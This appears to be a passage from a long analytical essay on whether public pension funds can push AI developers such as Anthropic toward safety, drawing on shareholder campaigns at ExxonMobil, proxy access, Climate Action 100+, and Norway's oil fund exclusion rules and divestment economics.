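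The council's best-known campaign concerned Snap, the owner of Snapchat. In 2017 the council and a group of large investors wrote to the company to protest against its plan to sell non-voting shares to the public, but Snap went ahead. Later that year, after further pressure from investors, S&P Dow Jones stopped admitting companies with several share classes to the S&P 500. The rule penalized excluded companies because funds tracking the index would not have to buy their shares. S&P dropped it in 2023. The council also asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq in 2018 to require a seven-year limit on unequal voting rights at newly listed companies, but neither did.

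The pension funds' letters had more effect on an index provider than on the company they criticised, and that effect lasted only six years. Exchanges and index providers compete for large listings, so they have little reason to turn away a company worth more than $1 trillion. Investors also keep buying shares in companies with unequal votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. That record makes it hard for a pension fund to tell its members that refusing to buy will save them money, though it doesn't prove that unequal votes improve returns, since the most promising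 founders may be best able to demand them.

### Owning an AI developer through a venture fund

Some state pension funds owned part of Anthropic well before it went public. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest public plans were about to profit from the AI boom long before politicians' proposals for a national fund could take effect. Most of these plans probably invested through venture capital firms, which chose Anthropic for them.

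A venture fund is usually a limited partnership. The venture firm, as general partner, chooses the investments, negotiates with the companies and votes the shares. The limited partners, such as pension funds and universities, supply nearly all the money and can't lose more than they commit, but they leave the decisions to the general partner. A limited partner that started to run the business could lose its protection from the partnership's debts, although Delaware law lets it give advice and vote on certain matters concerning the partnership itself.

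Suppose a state pension fund supplies $100 million of a $1 billion venture fund that owns 0.5% of an AI developer. The pension fund's interest is a tenth of that holding, or 0.05% of the developer. If the developer is worth $1.5 trillion, that interest is worth $750 million before the venture firm takes its share of the profit, commonly 20%. But the pension fund has no vote at the developer, no right to inspect its records and no standing to sue its directors, because the venture fund owns the shares.

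Before the flotation, Anthropic's preferred shareholders elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. Spark may have a great deal of influence. A pension plan that had invested with Spark could have asked the firm about safety, but Razavi owed her duties as a director to Anthropic and its shareholders, and Spark had no obligation to follow one limited partner's wishes.

A pension fund has its best chance to influence a venture firm before committing money. The fund can ask how the firm examines AI companies' safety practices, and negotiate a side letter that requires the firm to report serious incidents. Large pension funds can often get a seat on the partnership's advisory committee, which mainly deals with conflicts of interest. However, the most successful firms usually have more interested investors than they need, and may prefer those that ask for less.

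After a flotation, once any ban on early sales has ended, the venture firm may sell its shares and pay out cash, or it may give the shares to its limited partners. If it gives them the shares, the pension fund in the example could receive several million Anthropic voting shares, far more than it needs to sue over the public-benefit duty. Many pension funds sell such shares quickly because their venture capital staff do not manage listed stocks. A fund that cared about AI safety could instead pass them to the team that votes its other shares.

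### Whom founder control keeps out

Anthropic's defenders see its structure as protecting safety decisions from investors who want faster growth. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' votes were meant to shield leaders from outside shareholder pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Amodei's stake at only about 2%, so without extra votes the founders could soon have lost control. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's lawyers gave a similar reason for its design, writing that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and wanted governance to match.

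Anthropic's conduct gives this view some support. In February 2026 it refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled it a supply chain risk in response. Reuters reported that some investors urged the company to calm the dispute, but Anthropic kept its restrictions. On 30 November, eleven days after the flotation, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay went further than Mowshowitz had expected from the prospectus, in which he found no willingness to slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Public shareholders who disliked the delay had no vote that could reverse it.

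But Anthropic resisted the Defense Department before its founders had any extra votes, so it did not need Class F to make that decision. Class F may matter more now that investors can sell their shares within seconds and see the price fall.

The same protection would help managers who wanted to take more risk. Also in February, Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that pausing would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. Under the policy, the board approves such changes after consulting the trust, so the bodies meant to protect the mission did not prevent this one. If public funds had objected, they could have written a letter. Today they could also file a proposal, but the founders could defeat it on their own.

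So far, though, there is little sign that the founders are blocking a large group of investors who want more safety. At Alphabet, the AI proposals closest to safety won an estimated 19% and 29% of the outside vote. Proposals with similar support at Anthropic would fail even without the founders' share. For now, a public fund that wants stricter testing has more to gain from persuading other shareholders that testing matters than from opposing Class F, though even if it persuaded them, the founders' 50.1% could still outvote them.

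Founder control also doesn't protect a company from commercial pressure created by its contracts. Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year of September 2026. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it can afford a delay of several weeks. Whoever held the votes, a delay of years would leave it paying for computers without the revenue it had counted on.

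In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its undisputed authority to dismiss Altman, but he was back within four days after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The episode shows that investors and staff can defeat directors without casting a vote. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so how a board would fare in a dispute over a dangerous model remains untested by this case. Anthropic's trustees would need employees' support in a similar crisis, especially because employees can join the founders in overruling them.

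## What pressure on oil companies and boards achieved

At Alphabet and Anthropic the founders can defeat any proposal, so votes there are a poor guide to what investors could get elsewhere. Most large Western oil companies have no controlling founder, and public funds have pressed them over climate change for more than a decade. Researchers have measured some of the results of that pressure, but nobody has yet done the same for AI safety.

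### Three new directors at ExxonMobil

In December 2020, a week-old hedge fund called Engine No. 1 said it would nominate four candidates for ExxonMobil's twelve-member board. It held only 0.02% of the shares, according to *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021), by the law firm Skadden.

Exxon was vulnerable because it had done badly for its shareholders. Van Wert (2021), in *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil*, reports that the company's market value had halved in ten years while its net debt rose from $8 billion to $63 billion. The hedge fund Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon was developing oil that would be profitable only above $87 a barrel, compared with $47 to $60 at its rivals. Exxon planned to put $3 billion of a $125 billion budget into hydrogen and carbon capture. Engine No. 1 wanted directors with energy experience, tighter control of spending, a plan for the move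 to clean energy and a new pay scheme for executives.

CalSTRS, the California teachers' fund, owned more than $300 million of Exxon's stock and endorsed the challengers at once. Charlie Penner, who ran the campaign, then held over a hundred meetings with institutional shareholders. Exxon appointed three new directors of its own, which won over another hedge fund, but CalSTRS soon repeated its support for the challengers. CalPERS and New York State's pension fund also backed them. Chief Investment Officer's *The Exxon Vote* explains that all three funds preferred voting to selling their shares.

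Exxon refused to meet the challengers. Its chief executive, Darren Woods, told shareholders that electing them would "derail our progress and jeopardize your dividend", according to Bloomberg's *Exxon CEO Is Dealt Stinging Setback at Hands of New Activist*. Two days before the meeting, the company promised to add two more directors, one with climate experience. On 26 May 2021 shareholders elected three of the four challengers.

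| Challenger | Votes | Index managers in favour | Pension funds in favour | Elected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaisa Hietala | 1,511 million | BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street | All three | Yes |
| Gregory Goff | 1,426 million | BlackRock, Vanguard | All three | Yes |
| Alexander Karsner | 1,218 million | BlackRock, State Street | All three | Yes |
| Anders Runevad | 295 million | None | All three | No |

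The three index managers held about 21% of the shares but cast nearly 30% of the votes, because many other shareholders did not vote. Runevad, whom the pension funds supported but the index managers did not, won about a fifth as many votes as Goff. The pension funds' votes therefore mattered less than their early backing, which made a tiny hedge fund look respectable to larger investors.

Penner had presented climate change as a question of competent management, and the same approach worked for other proposals at the meeting. A proposal for a report on Exxon's climate lobbying won 64.2% of the vote, while one for an audit of its environmental spending, presented as a check on greenwashing, won 5.4%.

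### Exxon after the vote

Exxon did increase its spending on cleaner energy. In late 2021 it promised $15 billion for lower-emission projects over six years, and in January 2022 it said it aimed to reach net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. It later raised the planned spending to as much as $30 billion for 2025 to 2030, then cut it to about $20 billion in December 2025. Even the reduced plan is more than five times as large per year as the $3 billion plan of 2020, although it covers more kinds of project.

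But Exxon also expanded its main business. In 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer, a shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. Exxon's output rose from 3.7 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2021 to 4.3 million in 2024. The company reports releasing less greenhouse gas per barrel from its own operations, but it has refused to set a target for the much larger emissions from customers burning its fuel.

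It is hard to say how much of this the new directors caused. Other oil companies also set climate targets in those years, and in 2022 the US government increased its tax credits for carbon capture. Oil prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine, making the business that Engine No. 1 had criticised very profitable. Exxon's shares rose from about $59 on the day of the vote to about $110 at the end of 2022.

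The contest also did not make Exxon more welcoming to shareholder proposals. In January 2024 it sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and the Dutch group Follow This, in a Texas federal court to block a shareholder vote on their proposal for faster emissions cuts. They withdrew the proposal, but Exxon continued the suit. The judge dismissed the claim against Follow This for lack of jurisdiction, and ended the case in June after Arjuna promised not to file such a proposal again.

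CalPERS voted against Exxon's whole board in protest. *Oil Fund VoteWatch* (Brooks, 2024) records that Norway's fund opposed the lead director, citing intimidation of shareholders. Every director won re-election, including the three Engine No. 1 had nominated. Investors who had helped elect those three could not count on them to defend other shareholders' right to file proposals.

### Changing the rules for boards

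Investors have succeeded more consistently when they asked for changes to board rules. The clearest example is proxy access, the right of long-term shareholders to put their own director candidates on the company's ballot. In November 2014 the New York City Comptroller, who oversees the city's five pension funds, asked 75 companies to adopt it. The usual terms became a 3% stake held for three years, and several shareholders could combine their holdings to reach 3% (Bhandari, Iliev and Kalodimos, 2016, *Governance Changes through Shareholder Initiatives*).

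Proxy access was extremely rare before shareholders began filing proposals for it. They filed more than 300, and over 250 companies adopted it between 2012 and 2016, according to the published version of *Governance Changes through Shareholder Initiatives* (2020). This is the best supported of the outcomes researchers have studied. Anyone can confirm adoption by reading a company's bylaws, and so many companies probably would not have adopted the same terms within a few years unless shareholders had asked.

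The campaign was less successful at reaching the companies that most needed proxy access. Bhandari and colleagues identified these companies by how far their shares fell on a day in 2010 when US regulators unexpectedly suspended a rule that would have required proxy access everywhere. The companies whose shares fell most were presumably those where investors had expected the rule to help most. Shareholders were no more likely to file proposals at these companies, and managers there resisted harder. Most adoptions came at large companies that were already well governed. Shareholders have hardly ever used proxy access since, so its value lies mainly in the threat that they could.

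Private talks with companies also succeeded more often on governance. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015) summarises a study by Karakaş, Elroy Dimson and Xi Li of one large asset manager's dealings with 613 American companies from 1999 to 2009. Of the manager's 2,152 attempts to win changes, 18% succeeded. The rate was 24% for corporate governance and 13% for environmental and social matters, and success took almost a year and a half on average. Working with other investors helped, particularly on environmental and social requests. However, the study relied on the manager's own records of success, and a manager that sells responsible investing has a reason to overstate its success.

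### Disclosure and climate targets

Climate Action 100+ is the largest collective attempt to apply this kind of pressure. It began in 2017 with 225 investors and grew to more than 700 by 2023. Several members then left amid Republican accusations that it was a "climate cartel". On average, members' combined stake in each targeted company rose from 4% to 19.5%. Members asked the companies for board oversight of climate risk, better disclosure and targets in line with the Paris Agreement.

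*Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2026) compares the targeted companies with other large emitters in the same industries, before and after the campaign began. The coalition chose its first 100 targets by ranking companies on emissions in one database, then picked 61 more by judgement. This difference is useful because investors could have favoured companies that already planned to improve when picking the 61, but not when choosing the first 100.

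Hastreiter measured disclosure by using a language model to find climate-related sentences in the annual reports of 425 companies. The campaign had no detectable effect on disclosure. It also had no detectable effect on carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of output, at 226 companies. The carbon intensity estimate was close to zero with a small margin of error, so a large effect is unlikely.

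The campaign made companies' targets for 2035 and 2050 clearly more ambitious, but not their targets for 2025. Most of the effect came from the 61 hand-picked companies. Their 2050 targets improved by 1.16 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, while those of the first 100 companies improved by 0.42, a result that could easily be due to chance. The coalition's influence also didn't generally grow with the size of its stake, which is a reason to doubt that adding up investors' assets will give them influence over AI developers.

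The study may understate the coalition's influence if the coalition's example also influenced companies in the comparison group. The coalition began asking for actual emissions cuts only in 2023, after the study's emissions data end. Hastreiter works for a research centre that supplies the coalition with data, but that would be more of a reason to doubt a favourable result than this one. Climate Action 100+'s *Progress Update 2025* (2026) cites "emerging evidence" that companies under long-term engagement are advancing faster on emissions goals. Faster progress alone does not show that the investors caused it, especially where they chose companies that were already likely to improve.

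Setting a distant target also doesn't mean that a company will cut its emissions soon. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) find little evidence that companies make large or immediate cuts after adopting net zero commitments. Much of the evidence for NBIM's own climate engagement concerns the adoption of such targets. Companies can also set modest targets. In May 2021 most Chevron shareholders voted for cuts in emissions from customers' use of its products, according to Climate Action 100+'s *In stunning vote shareholders elect two new directors put forth by shareholders* (2021). Five months later Chevron set a target that included those emissions, but it required carbon intensity to fall by only about 5% between 2016 and 2028.

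### Cleaner plants

The strongest evidence of a physical effect comes from the same New York City campaign that spread proxy access. The Comptroller chose some companies because of their large reserves of coal, oil and gas. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2026) matched each of these with a similar company in the same industry that the campaign had not targeted. It then compared the mandatory reports that factories and power plants file with the US Environmental Protection Agency on each toxic chemical they release, covering the three years before and the three years after the campaign reached each targeted company.

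Toxic releases relative to sales fell about 15% more at the targeted companies' plants. Production did not change. The plants captured more leaks, modified equipment and treated more waste, and power plants spent more on pollution controls. Companies the Comptroller targeted over board diversity or executive pay did not reduce their pollution, which suggests that managers responded to the environmental demand and not just to publicity.

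Air monitors within two miles of the targeted plants also recorded a 29.5% fall in fine particles. That drop seems surprisingly large, since these monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other sources, and most of the other common pollutants measured did not change significantly.

This is a better test than most because cleaner air benefits people living nearby, whatever a company promises for 2050. But the Comptroller did not choose companies at random, and the formal proposals were for proxy access, not lower toxic releases. The campaign's environmental complaint was about climate change, and the evidence on greenhouse gases covers fewer plants. Physical results matter more than changes in board rules, but they are less well established because the evidence comes from one careful study of one campaign, with these limits.

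### Whether shareholders gained

The cleaner plants seem to have cost shareholders money. Profitability at the targeted companies fell by 3.3 percentage points relative to matched companies, and their shares underperformed in the weeks after investors learned of the proposals. An earlier version of the paper by Naaraayanan and colleagues found no loss of financial performance, so this result is more sensitive to the method than the finding that pollution fell. The collapse in oil prices from 2014 may also have hurt targeted companies with large reserves more than the companies matched with them.

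Investors liked proxy access itself. Bhandari and colleagues found that when the Comptroller announced the campaign, shares in the 75 companies rose by an average of 0.53% after adjusting for the market. The two results are compatible if shareholders valued the right to nominate directors but disliked paying for pollution controls.

From 1992, CalPERS published an annual Focus List of companies whose performance and governance it wanted to improve. According to TIAS's *Monitoring the monitor* (2008), the finance scholar Brad Barber studied 115 of them and found that their share prices rose by an average of 0.23% on the day CalPERS named them. Barber estimated the total gain at $3.1 billion, but this figure is very uncertain because the average gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero when the calculation gave larger companies more weight. Johnson, Goebel and colleagues found that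 prices fell at first.

Supporters often cite a much larger "CalPERS effect". The consultants Wilshire calculated that companies trailed their industry peers by 36.1% in the three years before CalPERS intervened and beat them by 11.2% in the five years after, according to Mondo Visione's *CalPERS Effect Continues to Improve Company Performance*. But a fund that selects companies after they have performed very badly will usually see some recover without its help, as Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor at the University of Washington, argued in an interview reported by PLANSPONSOR. He also criticised the benchmarks in such studies. Barber cautioned that estimates of the long-run gains were imprecise and that CalPERS's activism might not have caused them.

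Dimson, Karakaş and Li found more favourable results. Shares in companies that agreed to the asset manager's requests gained 7.1% over the following year, after adjusting for company size, while shares in companies that refused showed no reaction. Companies that were already improving may have been more willing to agree, so the requests may not have caused the gain. Together, these studies give little reason to think that asking for better governance harms shareholders, but they don't show that every worthwhile change pays for itself.

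### Norway's votes at Shell and BP

Norway's fund has been cautious in its votes at oil companies. In March 2024 Shell weakened its 2030 climate target. Two months later the shareholder group Follow This and 27 institutional investors put forward a proposal asking Shell to align its medium-term targets, including those for emissions from customers' use of its products, with the Paris Agreement. NBIM, which manages Norway's fund, voted against the proposal. It said that Shell met NBIM's climate expectations and that it had asked the company for further disclosure. The Norwegian investors KLP, DNB and Storebrand voted in favour, and the proposal won 18.6% of the vote.

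Brooks, who works for the Norwegian environmental group Future in Our Hands, calls this a missed opportunity. The fund owned about 3% of Shell, and Brooks cites research suggesting that announcing its votes early can sway another 2.7%. Even with all those votes, the proposal would have won only about a quarter of the total.

At BP, where the fund owned 2.98%, it sided with the board again in April 2026. It supported the election of the chair, Albert Manifold, and the withdrawal of two earlier resolutions on climate reporting, which BP said newer standards had replaced. It also opposed a proposal from the climate group ACCR asking for more detail on how BP's spending plans, including those for oil and gas, served shareholders. *Norway's sovereign wealth fund supports BP chair's election* (Manila Times, 2026) reports that the fund considered ACCR's request too prescriptive. ACCR replied that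 it had asked only for transparency and that the fund was acting against shareholders' interests.

The objection to ACCR's proposal is hard to accept without a fuller explanation. BP could explain its spending plans and still decide for itself where to drill, and the request resembles the questions about returns that persuaded cautious investors at Exxon.

Future in Our Hands has since examined 23 votes from 2025 that it considered priorities, at 12 oil and gas producers. NBIM opposed directors in three of those votes, at Petrobras, ExxonMobil and Chevron, according to ESG News' *Norway Wealth Fund Faces NGO Scrutiny Over Climate Voting Record*. The group sees this as a retreat from active engagement. NBIM replied that voting is one of several tools and that it still talks directly with companies, including the largest emitters, about reaching net zero by 2050.

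The votes a campaign group chooses to highlight are not a neutral sample, and a fund may reasonably support a director while criticising the company in private. But Shell weakened its climate target while one of its largest shareholders was talking to it about climate.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Researchers could measure the New York campaign's effect on pollution because the law already required plants to report their releases. No comparable public register covers AI safety. A developer can report more tests without making its models safer, and the number of known incidents may rise because the developer looks harder for them. Even carbon emissions proved difficult to measure. Hastreiter found that only 46 of the companies on Climate Action 100+'s list appeared among the 100 largest emitters in another widely used database. Investors in AI would benefit from pressing for standard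 incident reports early, because later claims of success will be hard to check without them.

Funds also have less time to influence AI developers, which release new models every few months. The asset manager in Dimson, Karakaş and Li's study typically needed almost a year and a half to succeed, and Climate Action 100+ had no measurable effect on carbon intensity after five years. A fund that starts private talks about one model's safety tests may finish them after the company has replaced that model, so it should ask for a standing procedure that applies to every release.

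The challenger won at Exxon because shareholders could outvote management. Shareholders can't do that at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic. They can at Microsoft and Amazon, where a challenger with a tiny stake might also win if the index fund managers supported it. But replacing directors there would give investors only indirect influence over OpenAI and Anthropic, in which the two companies own large minority stakes.

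There are far fewer leading AI developers than large polluters, so engaging with them takes less work. Climate Action 100+ spread its efforts over 169 companies, whereas a few public funds could share technical staff and question every major AI developer in detail. But the results would be harder to evaluate, because there are hardly any similar companies that the funds could leave alone for comparison.

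The financial case for a campaign on AI safety is weaker for now. Engine No. 1 could point to ten years of poor returns, whereas AI companies have made their shareholders a great deal of money. A safety campaign would have to persuade investors that past returns hide a serious risk, or that the rest of their portfolios would gain enough to make up for the cost. The New York campaign suggests that managers will sometimes accept such costs. Companies eventually adopted nearly 90% of its proxy access proposals as rules, and Naaraayanan and colleagues found from company filings that managers regarded the campaign as a credible threat.

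The most promising request to Microsoft or Amazon would probably be for a board rule requiring directors to review a frontier model's dangerous-capability tests before its release, and to state publicly each time that they have done so. Investors have won changes to board rules before, and they could check compliance within months.

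## Norway's exclusion rules and the choice between selling and staying

Norway's fund kept its Shell shares after Shell weakened its climate target, though it could have sold them. For two decades, the fund had ethical rules that allowed Norges Bank to exclude a company, meaning the fund sold any shares it held and bought no more. In November 2025, parliament suspended the rules because the government feared they would force the fund to sell its shares in some of the biggest companies in AI.

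### How exclusion worked

The process usually started with the Council on Ethics, an independent body of five people with a staff of nine. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the council assessed 363 companies in 2025 and recommended excluding 17.

Some grounds for exclusion concern what a company makes. They cover tobacco, recreational cannabis, large coal businesses and weapons that breach humanitarian principles in normal use, such as nuclear weapons and cluster munitions. Other grounds concern conduct and apply where there is an "unacceptable risk" that a company contributes to serious human rights violations, abuses in war, severe environmental damage, gross corruption or certain other serious wrongs. A last clause covers "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms".

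Before recommending exclusion for conduct, the Council showed the company a draft and invited comments. Norges Bank then had to consider whether engagement might work better. It could exclude the company, place it under observation for some years, or talk to it. When the bank announced an exclusion, the Council published its reasoning. The Council on Ethics' *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025* counts 88 exclusions on its advice over those eleven years. In seven other cases, the Council recommended exclusion and the bank chose observation. The bank followed up ten more companies through engagement, and it excluded 65 companies over coal on its own initiative.

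None of the grounds mentions AI, although the Council has handled cases about surveillance technology that enables serious abuses. A developer whose model helped a terrorist make a pathogen would not itself be producing weapons, so the Council would have to show that the developer contributed to the harm. The committee that laid the basis for the rules in 2004 considered an investor complicit only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable and systematically connected to the company's operations. That standard might cover a developer that released a model after its own tests had repeatedly shown this danger, but almost certainly not one that merely tested less than its rivals.

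### The vote of November 2025

In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar because the Israeli military used the company's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said the Council planned to look soon at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, according to *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (Financial Times story in The Irish Times, 2025). A United Nations special rapporteur had accused all three of giving Israel almost government-wide access to their cloud and AI technology.

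Parliament voted 85 to 17 on 4 November to suspend new exclusions, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). The minority Labour government relied on conservative votes because its allies on the left opposed the change. Three days later the finance ministry issued interim guidelines, and the government appointed a commission to review the system.

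Stoltenberg argued that selling a technology giant would undermine the fund's purpose as a broad index fund. The seven biggest American technology companies made up more than 15% of the fund's shareholdings, and the fund pays for about a quarter of the national budget. In Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025), he said the Caterpillar sale could have become a "template" for selling up to $230 billion of technology shares. He also said the United States had publicly raised concerns about it. The Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) adds a less political reason, that the line between military and civilian technology has blurred.

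Cecilie Hellestveit, a specialist in the law of war, resigned from the Council in protest. She said in Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) that the decision "had no root in reality". By contrast, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* describes it as increasingly possible at the time that the Council would recommend excluding major technology companies.

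The government's fear was reasonable, but "forced" is too strong. The Council was willing to hold a company responsible for fairly indirect involvement, since Caterpillar had supplied its bulldozers through the American authorities and the military modified them afterwards. But it also asked whether a company had specially adapted its product for use in the conflict, and ordinary cloud storage would probably not meet that test. Norges Bank could also have refused to sell, though it would then have had to explain publicly why it was keeping Alphabet after selling Caterpillar.

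### What the commission proposed

The commission, led by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, reported on 15 October 2026. The table compares its plan with the old and interim rules.

| | Until November 2025 | Interim rules | Commission's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Ethics | Recommends exclusion or observation | Sends the bank its findings | Assesses the risk but recommends no measure |
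| Norges Bank | Decides, after considering engagement | Engages, votes or sells within its ordinary mandate | Normally engages first, may exclude later |
| What the public sees | The bank's decision and the Council's advice | No risk assessments | Exclusions and the reasons for them, but not the Council's advice |

NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) describes the new division of work and an exception that would let the fund own nuclear weapons producers based in allied nuclear states. One of the commission's members teaches at NHH, a business school. Tveitdal's *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026) reports that financial considerations could sometimes outweigh ethical ones. This would favour the largest companies, since excluding them costs the fund most.

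*Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026) describes the plan to keep the Council's advice private. If the Council warned the bank about an AI developer and the bank chose to talk to the company, the public might never learn of the warning. Outsiders could not then judge whether the talks had achieved anything.

The proposals are not yet in force. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the prime minister said the government would consult before making its own proposal. The Greens, the Socialist Left and the Liberals attacked the nuclear exception, the Progress Party welcomed it, and the Conservatives called the report a good starting point. In December 2026 the interim rules still applied, so Norges Bank could lift old exclusions but not impose new ones. Norway's trade union confederation, LO (2026), reports that Stoltenberg expects an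 updated framework from 2027.

### What selling does to a company

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a worsening organisation by leaving (exit) or by staying and complaining (voice). Shareholders exit by selling and use voice by voting and engaging with the company. People take complaints more seriously when those complaining could leave, but the people who care most may leave first and stop pressing for change. If a public fund sold its shares in an AI developer over safety, the developer would lose one of the few shareholders likely to vote for better testing.

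Robert Heinkel, Alan Kraus and Josef Zechner showed how exit might still change a company in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (2001). When ethical investors refuse to hold polluters, other investors have to hold more of those shares and so carry more of the risk. They accept this only at a lower price, which gives them a higher expected return and raises the company's cost of capital. If the fall in the share price costs shareholders more than cleaning up would, the company cleans up. When the model used realistic figures, ethical investors had to control more than 20% of invested money before any polluter cleaned up.

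Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen worked out the size of the effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). For companies about as volatile as the whole market, the rise in the cost of capital is roughly

*Δr = P × T × D/(1 − D) × (1 − ρ²)*

Here *P* is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, and *T* is the targeted companies' fraction of the market. *D* is the fraction of all investors' wealth held by those who refuse to own the targeted companies, and *ρ* is the correlation between these companies' returns and those of other shares. When *ρ* is near one, the effect almost disappears, because other investors can buy the targeted companies' shares and sell similar ones. For ethical investing in the United States, Berk and van Binsbergen calculated an effect on the cost of capital of less than 0.005 percentage points. Raising it by one percentage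 point would require the participation of investors with more than 80% of all wealth.

Suppose Norway's fund, with 1.5% of the world's listed shares, excludes an AI company worth $2 trillion in a market worth $110 trillion. If *P* is 5% and *ρ* is 0.7, the company's cost of capital rises by about 0.0007 percentage points. For a company valued at 25 times its yearly payout to shareholders, that lowers the share price by less than 0.02%, or about $350 million in total market value. A $10 billion safety programme would cost shareholders far more than the exclusion. Investors with about 30% of the market would have to join Norway before the programme became cheaper. If the shares were twice as volatile as the market, the effect would be four times as large and about 10% would be enough. No group of public funds that size has agreed to exclude a company over AI.

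Real markets may react more strongly than the formula implies. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares had earned more than comparable shares, as expected if many investors avoid them. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi later attributed the extra return to these companies' high profitability and cautious investment. Tobacco companies kept making cigarettes even if investors' avoidance did raise their cost of capital.

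The evidence on Norway's exclusions is thin. Roland Beck and Michael Fidora of the European Central Bank examined the early ones in *The Impact of Sovereign Wealth Funds on Global Financial Markets* (2008) and found no effect on share prices. Their sample was small, and the fund is now far larger. The fund also normally sells before it announces an exclusion, so price changes on the day of the announcement would mostly reflect the bad publicity. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan (1999) also found that the boycott of companies doing business in South Africa under apartheid had little visible effect on those companies' share prices.

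### Companies that need new money

A fund that sells its shares takes no money from the company. Alphabet can pay for research out of its profits, so a slightly lower share price would mainly affect its owners and the staff it pays in shares. Its founders could ignore the lower price as easily as they ignore shareholder proposals that fail.

A developer that spends more than it earns has to keep selling shares or borrowing. Suppose a private AI company worth $500 billion needs $50 billion, and public funds that would have supplied $10 billion refuse because it will not publish its safety tests. To replace that money, the company lowers its valuation to $450 billion. The new investors pay $50 billion for 10% of a company that is worth $550 billion once their money is included, so their stock is worth $55 billion. The existing owners lose $5 billion, which is almost certainly more than publishing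 the tests would cost them, and they could lose a similar amount at the next funding round.

The refusal works here because a private round depends on a few large investors, and finding another takes time. A refusal would be much less effective in a public sale such as Anthropic's flotation, where other buyers would probably have replaced any public fund that stayed away. Investors have more power when money is scarce, for instance after a fall in AI shares. Singapore's GIC, which helped lead a private Anthropic round, is better placed to use this power than Norway's fund, which cannot buy private stakes. But Norway's fund buys bonds, and the Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) cover bonds as well as shares. Refusing to buy newly issued bonds withholds money from the company itself, although other lenders will usually provide it.

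Depriving a company of money can also backfire. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue, in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2022), found that heavily polluting companies became more polluting when their cost of capital rose, perhaps because they put quick returns ahead of long-term improvements. An AI developer running out of cash might likewise release a model early or cut safety staff. A fund that withholds money should therefore say exactly what would persuade it to invest, and ask for something the company can still afford.

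### When voting does better

Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared selling with voting in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In their model, companies can either pay to operate cleanly or harm outsiders. Investors hold diversified portfolios, and some care a little about other people's welfare. Each share has one vote, a majority can bind the company, and shareholders vote as though their own vote will decide the result.

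Under these assumptions, shareholders need only a little concern for others to vote for safety. Suppose the $10 billion safety programme prevents $30 billion of expected harm. A shareholder with one millionth of the company pays $10,000 towards it. If they value a dollar of harm to strangers at only one cent, preventing the harm is worth $300 million to them, so they vote for the programme. If most shareholders feel this way, the company adopts it. Shareholders must care much more before they will sell, because a seller gives up a good investment for a tiny effect on the company, and selfish investors buy the shares. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales conclude that voting achieves the best result for society when a majority of investors care even slightly. When most investors are purely selfish, selling works better, though it generally falls short of the best result too.

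Two of the assumptions fail at Alphabet, where the founders' shares carry ten votes each and shareholder proposals are advisory. Microsoft and Amazon give each share one vote, but proposals are advisory there too, so shareholders would have to replace directors to force a change. It is also doubtful that most investors would vote for safety, since the closest proposals at Alphabet won less than a third of outside votes. Some investors may have thought the requested reports were useless, though, so the results don't prove that those who voted against them were selfish.

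For a fund as large as Norway's, the difference in cost between voting and selling matters more than the choice of model. Voting costs almost nothing. The technology holdings that Stoltenberg wanted to protect were worth about a tenth of the fund, so excluding them would cost it $23 billion if they beat its other shares by ten percentage points in a year. The fund would need a strong reason other than influence to accept that risk.

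### Reasons to leave anyway

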